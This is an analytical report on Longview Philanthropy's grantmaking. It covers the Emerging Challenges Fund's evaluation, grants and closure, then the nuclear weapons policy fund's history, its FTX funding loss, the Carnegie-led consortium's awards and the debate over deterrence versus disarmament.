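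Townsend's main reservation was that some investigations were much less thorough than others, though larger grants generally came with more reasoning. Forecasts were optional, and Longview checked their accuracy only when it renewed a grant. The forecasts most likely to have failed were probably those for grants it didn't renew, so the checks were a weaker test of its judgment than Longview's description of its method suggests. Longview also had no fixed bar for funding. It ranked the available projects informally and funded the best, which Townsend came to accept as reasonable for an organization making relatively few grants.

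He also criticized the fund's public reports for leaving out the downsides that Longview had considered in private. He mostly blamed Giving What We Can, which had written the reports.

The conflict of interest was serious, and Townsend disclosed it at the start of his evaluation. Giving What We Can had proposed the fund, chosen Longview to run it and promoted it, and both organizations belonged to the same legal entity at the time. Townsend had also co-written the launch post. To reduce the conflict, Giving What We Can gave up its role in communications partway through the evaluation, and Longview took full ownership. The fund became the Emerging Challenges Fund that November, with no material change to its grantmaking.

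Townsend recommended the fund and decided to give it half the budget of Giving What We Can's new Risks and Resilience Fund, which pools donations and passes them to grantmakers it trusts. The other half went to the Long-Term Future Fund, because he could not justify saying which of the two did more good per dollar. He knew of no clearly better option, but he had not yet evaluated a competing fund at Founders Pledge. The evaluation is decent evidence that Longview investigates grants carefully, but much weaker evidence about what the grants achieved, because Townsend could check outcomes in so few cases.

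### Emergency money for Europe

The fund's 2024 grants totaled about $1.3 million, including $733,000 for six civil society organizations in the EU. The EU had invited them to help draft the AI Act's code of practice, which sets out how companies that make general-purpose AI models can comply with the law. Longview Philanthropy presented these grants as a model for the fund. The groups needed money quickly, the case for funding them was easy to explain, and they would be more credible in the negotiations if no single interest group paid for them.

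Of the fund's grants, these probably best illustrate a gap that large donors are badly placed to fill. Still, the independence they provide is limited. A group could truthfully say that its money came from many ordinary donors, but a critic could reply that a handful of Longview staff picked the group and that Coefficient Giving helps pay those staff members' salaries.

The other 2024 grants were $210,000 to the Council on Strategic Risks, $150,000 each to the Horizon Institute for Public Service and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and $50,000 to Pacific Forum for the talks between American and Chinese experts. Longview's partners jointly funded the Pacific Forum grant. Counting each European group separately, the fund's grants from 2022 to 2024 averaged about $100,000. The Frontier AI Fund paid its recipients roughly six times as much on average.

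The fund made six grants in 2025. Some supported talks between the United States and China on AI and arms control, and AI policy in the United States and Europe, including programs to bring talent into government. Others paid for research on what AI systems can do, whether they could speed up biological misuse, and how rapid progress might affect society. The fund had begun by spreading its money across separate risks, but almost all of the 2025 work, as described, involved AI.

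Longview reported that 2,171 donors gave $1.5 million in 2025, or about $690 each. The number of donors may be a running total, because Longview later said the fund had "more than 2,000" donors over its whole life. A good part of the money probably came through Giving What We Can. Its *Risks and Resilience Fund* lists transfers totaling roughly $600,000 between January and October 2025, which would be about two-fifths of the total if Longview counted them.

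### Closure

Longview stopped accepting new donations to the Emerging Challenges Fund in 2026. Gifts already in progress could still be included in the final grant round if they reached Giving What We Can by September 30. The fund had granted more than $3.5 million since its launch, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*. Longview said that running a public fund for several causes well takes sustained time and attention, and that its own advantage is in advising major donors.

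The $1.5 million that small donors gave in 2025 was between 2% and 2.5% of the $60 million to $70 million Longview moved that year, and fifteen people giving the $100,000 minimum for its private funds would have matched it. A public fund also needs public reports and a justification for every grant that outsiders can follow. If running the fund took even a twentieth of the staff's time, they would probably have moved more money by spending that time on large donors.

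The calculation leaves out some of the fund's purposes. Organizations that need to show broad support have lost a backer that could act within days, and Longview can't easily replace it with a few rich clients. Outsiders no longer get a regular list of Longview's grants and their amounts, while its AI funding is growing quickly and mostly goes through private channels.

When the Emerging Challenges Fund closed, small donors lost a fund that someone outside Longview had evaluated. Longview now points them to the Risks and Resilience Fund, an odd alternative because Longview says it has not evaluated the fund in depth and both of the fund's usual recipients were closing. Since 2023, it had split its money between the Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund.

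Giving What We Can says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it approached eight possible replacements and found only one ready for evaluation in 2026, Longview's own Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. It hoped to have results by December. If the results are good, some of the money that small donors give on Longview's suggestion will go back to Longview, for nuclear work only. Giving What We Can plans to hold the rest of the donations it receives from October onward until it has evaluated more grantmakers in early 2027.

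Donors who don't want to wait can choose a fund themselves. Giving What We Can's platform lists the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, the Founders Pledge fund and the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched to replace the Long-Term Future Fund. Giving What We Can doesn't recommend any of them yet because it hasn't evaluated them. For someone who cares mainly about AI, the Transformative AI Fund looks like the closest substitute, but it has a new team and little track record.

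Longview planned a last round of grants for late 2026 and a final report before the end of the year. In early December the fund's page still had no report. The report would be most useful if it described what the European groups and the six 2025 recipients did with their money, including anything that went badly.

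## Nuclear weapons policy: filling a gap left by a larger funder

Longview started its nuclear weapons policy program in December 2021, as the field's largest funder was leaving. It saw a chance to keep good people in the field and change what they worked on. The program includes the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, which may soon receive some small donors' money.

### MacArthur's exit

The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, had funded work on nuclear risks for more than three decades when it announced its final set of grants for this work in 2021. *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* (2022), by Kit Harris of Longview, gives two estimates of how much funding the field stood to lose. In the Peace and Security Funding Index, MacArthur's share was 54% of $51.9 million in 2018, or about $28 million. The evaluation firm ORS Impact put it at 45% of $81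 million, or about $36 million.

Both numbers look high as a guide to MacArthur's usual giving. The MacArthur Foundation says it made roughly $100 million in nuclear grants from 2015 to 2020, or about $17 million a year. Alexandra Toma's *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022) gives a similar average of $15 million, in a field that received about $47 million a year from private donors. Foundations sometimes record several years of a grant at once, which might explain the higher figure for 2018. Harris doesn't say what period the $81 million covers. By Toma's figures, the field was losing a third of its philanthropic money rather than half.

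The MacArthur Foundation's reason for leaving also matters, because the gap is worth filling only if the work was worth funding. The foundation had made a "big bet" on reducing the world's reliance on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials used in bombs. Staff explained in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that they "did not see a line of sight" to the strategy's goals in the time they had set. In Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, Valerie Chang, who ran the program, attributed the decision to a scheduled midpoint review.

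Failing to meet one ambitious target by a deadline is weak evidence against nuclear philanthropy in general, and Longview planned to fund different work. It cared most about war between the major powers. Harris expected the loss of funding to leave exceptional people in need of support, and he thought a field in upheaval would be easier to steer toward work on the worst risks.

### The first grant and the first team

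Longview's first nuclear grant was $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, a security policy institute in Washington. Most of it paid for work to develop and promote changes in what nuclear weapons governments buy and how they deploy them, so that a conventional war would be less likely to turn nuclear. Smaller parts paid for a fellowship to train new specialists and a pilot project on calculating the effects of nuclear weapons in a way more experts would accept. Longview liked the council's concrete proposals, its contacts in the American and international security communities, and its focus on conflicts involving the United States, Russia and China.

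To run the program, Longview hired Carl Robichaud, who until August 2021 had led the field's second-largest grantmaking program, at the Carnegie Corporation of New York. (This foundation is separate from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank that received a grant from the Emerging Challenges Fund.) Robichaud started as a contractor and was due to join full-time in September 2022. In April 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 over two years for his grantmaking, according to its *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking*.

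Longview also advertised for someone to lead the program with him, preferably from the effective altruism community, because it wanted a person with a strong grasp of longtermism. It hired Matthew Gentzel, who had been a policy researcher at OpenAI, an analyst at the US Department of Defense and a research director at a US government commission on AI. Harris wrote that the two leads could make up to $10 million in grants at first, and more if they found good enough projects.

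### The FTX money

The FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, awarded Longview $15 million in 2022 for Longview's own grantmaking. The two organizations had close ties. Kahn (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* that Longview's website listed as advisers Nick Beckstead, the Future Fund's chief executive, and William MacAskill, who also advised the fund.

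Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed that November. The Future Fund's leaders resigned, saying they believed it would be unable to honor many of its grants. In December Longview added a note to Harris's announcement saying that the nuclear budget was "now to be determined as we seek new funders for this work."

The note didn't mention FTX, whose Future Fund had planned to supply about $10 million a year for nuclear work before it collapsed. Longview's team was left with around $500,000 to allocate in 2023. Open Philanthropy was concentrating on AI and biosecurity and did not make up the difference. In June 2022, Toma had forecast that the field would be short by only about $5 million a year after MacArthur left, because she assumed Longview would bring in $10 million. Without that money, the shortfall by her figures would be close to the full $15 million.

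It is unclear how much of the $15 million award Longview got. The forum profile *Longview Philanthropy* once said Longview had "received" the award by July 2022, but it cited the Future Fund's list of grants, which is better evidence of what the fund promised than of what it paid.

Repayments don't settle the matter either. In *EV updates*, Robinson (2023) announced that Effective Ventures, the charity that housed Longview for a time, had paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, equal to everything it received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. That could include money meant for Longview, but the Future Fund had also awarded $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, another Effective Ventures project. Longview's award and this one add up to $28.9 million, more than Effective Ventures received, so part of the money either never arrived or went through another entity. According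 to *FTX Examiner Report*, the estate collected about $70 million from charities without going to court, but that total doesn't show whether Longview paid any of it.

### What the fund supports now

The program survived on other donors' money, and Robichaud and Gentzel co-manage its fund. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* describes three kinds of work, all aimed at the small group of people who make nuclear policy and their advisers.

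One is applied research, meaning detailed proposals that are ready for officials to use when politics allows. Another is training technically skilled people for government jobs. The third is unofficial and semi-official dialogue between rival powers. Diplomats call formal negotiations between governments Track 1. Track 2 talks bring together academics, retired officials and other private citizens, who can explore ideas without committing their governments. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials join them, usually in a personal capacity. Both kinds of meeting matter most when governments have stopped talking, because they preserve contacts and let each side learn what the other fears.

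New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear arsenals of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026, and no successor is under negotiation. Longview therefore wants research on what arms control could look like now, how to persuade reluctant governments to negotiate, and when the danger of escalation is highest. China is the hardest part of the problem. It has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, but Longview has warned that it could reach 1,500 by 2035, and a limit that suits the other two countries may not work once China is included.

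The fund's other main priority is how new technology, especially AI, affects deterrence. Deterrence depends on each side believing that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to strike back. AI that could reliably find submarines or mobile missile launchers would weaken that belief, and a leader who expects to lose weapons has a reason to fire them first. AI could also affect command and control, the systems that carry warnings to leaders and orders to the forces. A false alarm is more dangerous when leaders have little time and poor information. Longview's case for the fund, which Giving What We Can published in *Longview Philanthropy*, describes a "digital fog of war" in which faster weapons and dependence on digital systems create those conditions.

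### The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers

Much of the program's visible grantmaking now happens through a group of funders led by Carnegie Corporation of New York, Robichaud's former employer. Carnegie's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025) introduced the group in April 2025, with up to $10.2 million to spend over two years. Carnegie committed up to $4 million, and Longview, Founders Pledge, the peace foundation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor were to supply the rest. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish funder, joined in January 2026.

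Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025* argues that most promising nuclear projects cost more than a single funder can provide. This is plausible for the consortium's smaller members. Founders Pledge's catastrophic risks fund gave out $1.67 million in 2025, and the consortium's largest award would have used two-fifths of that.

The consortium works more like a shared application process than a common pot of money. All members assess the initial proposals, and outside experts review the ones that advance. Each member then decides what to fund and signs its own agreement with the recipient, according to Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks*, so a project needs only one willing funder.

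The first request for proposals opened in June 2025, offering $50,000 to $750,000 over up to two years, and drew nearly 500 applications. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists the 12 winners, which share $5.44 million. Longview helped fund ten of the awards, worth about $4.5 million in total, though the list doesn't show how much each funder contributed to each award.

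| Recipient | Total award | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | $680,000 | Tools for deterrence and for managing escalation |
| New America | $650,000 | Whether deterrence can be restored after it fails |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | $600,000 | Whether compliance with the Outer Space Treaty can be verified |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | $491,000 | Modeling the effects of nuclear war |
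| Council on Strategic Risks | $487,000 | Talks on keeping nuclear weapons out of space |
| Verification Research, Training and Information Centre | $473,500 | Estimating China's nuclear program from open sources |
| Perry World House, University of Pennsylvania | $385,000 | Confidence-building between the United States and China |
| Center for a New American Security | $317,500 | Stopping Russia from exploiting a war elsewhere |
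| Foreign Policy Research Institute | $275,000 | Modeling nuclear escalation in orbit |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | $190,000 | A shared agenda for China and the West |

All ten of these awards also had unnamed "other" funders, while the two awards Longview didn't support had none. Most likely, Longview brought those funders in, perhaps from among the donors it advises.

Three of the projects concern space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but provides no way to inspect a satellite for one. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology is studying whether verification is feasible, while the Council on Strategic Risks and two partners are holding a three-part dialogue on strengthening the treaty. The projects complement each other because governments are unlikely to agree to checks that nobody knows how to carry out.

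The estimate of China's program is a riskier project. Governments that know little about a rival's arsenal tend to plan for the worst, so a credible public estimate could slow an arms race. It could also speed one up if the number is higher than expected. The consortium seems to have noticed this problem, because its second call asks applicants with transparency projects to explain why their work would lower the risk of nuclear war rather than raise it.

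AI is less prominent in the winning projects than Longview's priorities would suggest. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025) lists AI first among its examples of emerging technologies, but none of the 12 winning projects mentions it in its title. The Perry World House project covers emerging technologies, and others may deal with AI without naming it in their titles.

Longview Philanthropy says the promising proposals in the first round totaled more than $68 million, over twelve times what the consortium awarded. If the proposals were as promising as Longview says, the field is short of money rather than ideas. The consortium has replaced only a modest part of what MacArthur gave. Its $10.2 million is about $5 million a year, and Carnegie, already a major nuclear funder, might have spent its $4 million on similar work anyway. The other members' share is about $3 million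 a year, a fifth of MacArthur's usual giving by Toma's estimate.

Robichaud was more hopeful at the launch. In Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025), he suggested that people might look back on the moment as the field's revival, with new donors and new experts coming in. The unnamed funders are some evidence of new donors, but there is less evidence of new experts. Although the first call welcomed newcomers and researchers without an institution, all 12 awards went to organizations, most of them well established.

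The second call closed on May 29, 2026. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) offers small grants of $50,000 to $200,000, partly to attract people early in their careers, and large grants of up to $1 million over three years. The consortium expected to announce decisions in late fall or winter and had announced none by early December. About $4.8 million of the original pledge remains, plus whatever the newest member and others add.

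Longview's claim that it would be the largest nuclear policy grantmaker of 2026 is hard to check because it publishes no total for the program. Around the time of the first awards, Carnegie Corporation of New York announced 20 grants of $300,000 to $800,000 each, or at least $6 million in total, although eight of them came from the consortium's call and may include other members' money. Longview would probably have to direct several million dollars beyond its part of the consortium to overtake Carnegie.

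### Working within deterrence, or against it

Longview calls its approach pragmatic. It assumes that the major powers will keep nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, and tries to make a war between them less likely and easier to stop. That means slowing arms races, keeping a conventional conflict from escalating by mistake, and opposing weapons that reward striking first. Longview criticizes other nonprofits for "chasing an array of nonproliferation and disarmament goals" when the field has too little money to pursue them all.

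The case for this is fairly strong. A war between the United States and Russia or China would probably kill far more people than any other nuclear conflict, so even a small reduction in its likelihood is worth a great deal. Officials are also more likely to listen to someone who accepts that they need a deterrent and offers a safer way to run it. The work can also succeed in small steps, such as a better hotline or a government's decision not to buy a weapon.

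People who want disarmament reply that a safer deterrent can still fail. Ploughshares, a foundation that has supported two Nobel Peace Prize-winning campaigns, began in 1981 with the physicist Owen Chamberlain's warning that nuclear weapons would destroy civilization unless people got rid of them. Ploughshares' *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026) points out that the world had over 56,000 warheads then and has a little over 12,000 now. Large reductions are clearly possible, but the end of the Cold War must explain much of the fall, and it is hard to say how much campaigners contributed.

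The two positions are closer than they sound. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, Michael Krepon wrote that deterrence must be paired with arms control until countries abolish nuclear weapons, and that arms control can't succeed without philanthropy. Toma's list of the field's most creative groups includes both the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons and the Council on Strategic Risks, Longview's first nuclear grantee.

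Toma disagrees with the usual approach more about method than about goals. Her argument applies to Longview, though she does not criticize it. Only governments can change nuclear policy, and in her view they do so in response to political power, which the field has hardly tried to build. She wanted donors to pay for lobbying, election spending, mass campaigns and professional public relations. She knew of only two groups focused on nuclear weapons that did serious political work, and she could recall the field hiring a public relations firm to help its experts only once in 15 years, during the effort to get New START ratified. The arms maker Lockheed Martin alone spent $12.8 million on lobbying in 2020.

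Her examples of the field's successes were New START, the Iran nuclear deal and a series of summits on securing nuclear material. The United States had already left the Iran deal, and New START has since ended too, which supports her argument. Experts can design a good agreement and see it lapse because too few voters or politicians will defend it. Research "on the shelf" has the same weakness, because it has no effect until someone in power wants it.

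The consortium has moved further from Toma's position. Its first call listed disarmament as a focus area, but its second did not. The second call also gives low priority to public awareness and general advocacy campaigns that have no clear way to influence decisions. It encourages some political work, such as educating legislators quickly when a particular decision is coming up.

Longview looks for problems that others neglect, so political work should interest it more than it seems to. Almost 500 applicants wanted money for the kinds of project the consortium supports, while Toma could count the serious political groups on one hand. However, a campaign large enough to matter might use up the whole budget, and grantees could lose their access to officials by taking sides. American charities can't pay for election campaigns and can lobby only within limits, and donors get no tax deduction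 for political gifts. But many of Longview's clients are rich enough to give without a deduction, and Longview could advise them on political gifts that its own fund can't make.

Neither approach is easy to test. James McKeon, a program officer at Carnegie, told Axios that every day without a nuclear attack could count as a success, but that funders wanted to be more specific. They need to be, because such days were the norm long before any of these grants. Toma doubted that politicians would ever say what had really changed their minds. Narrower evidence would be more useful, such as an official adopting a grantee's proposal, or two governments using a channel that a dialogue had kept open.
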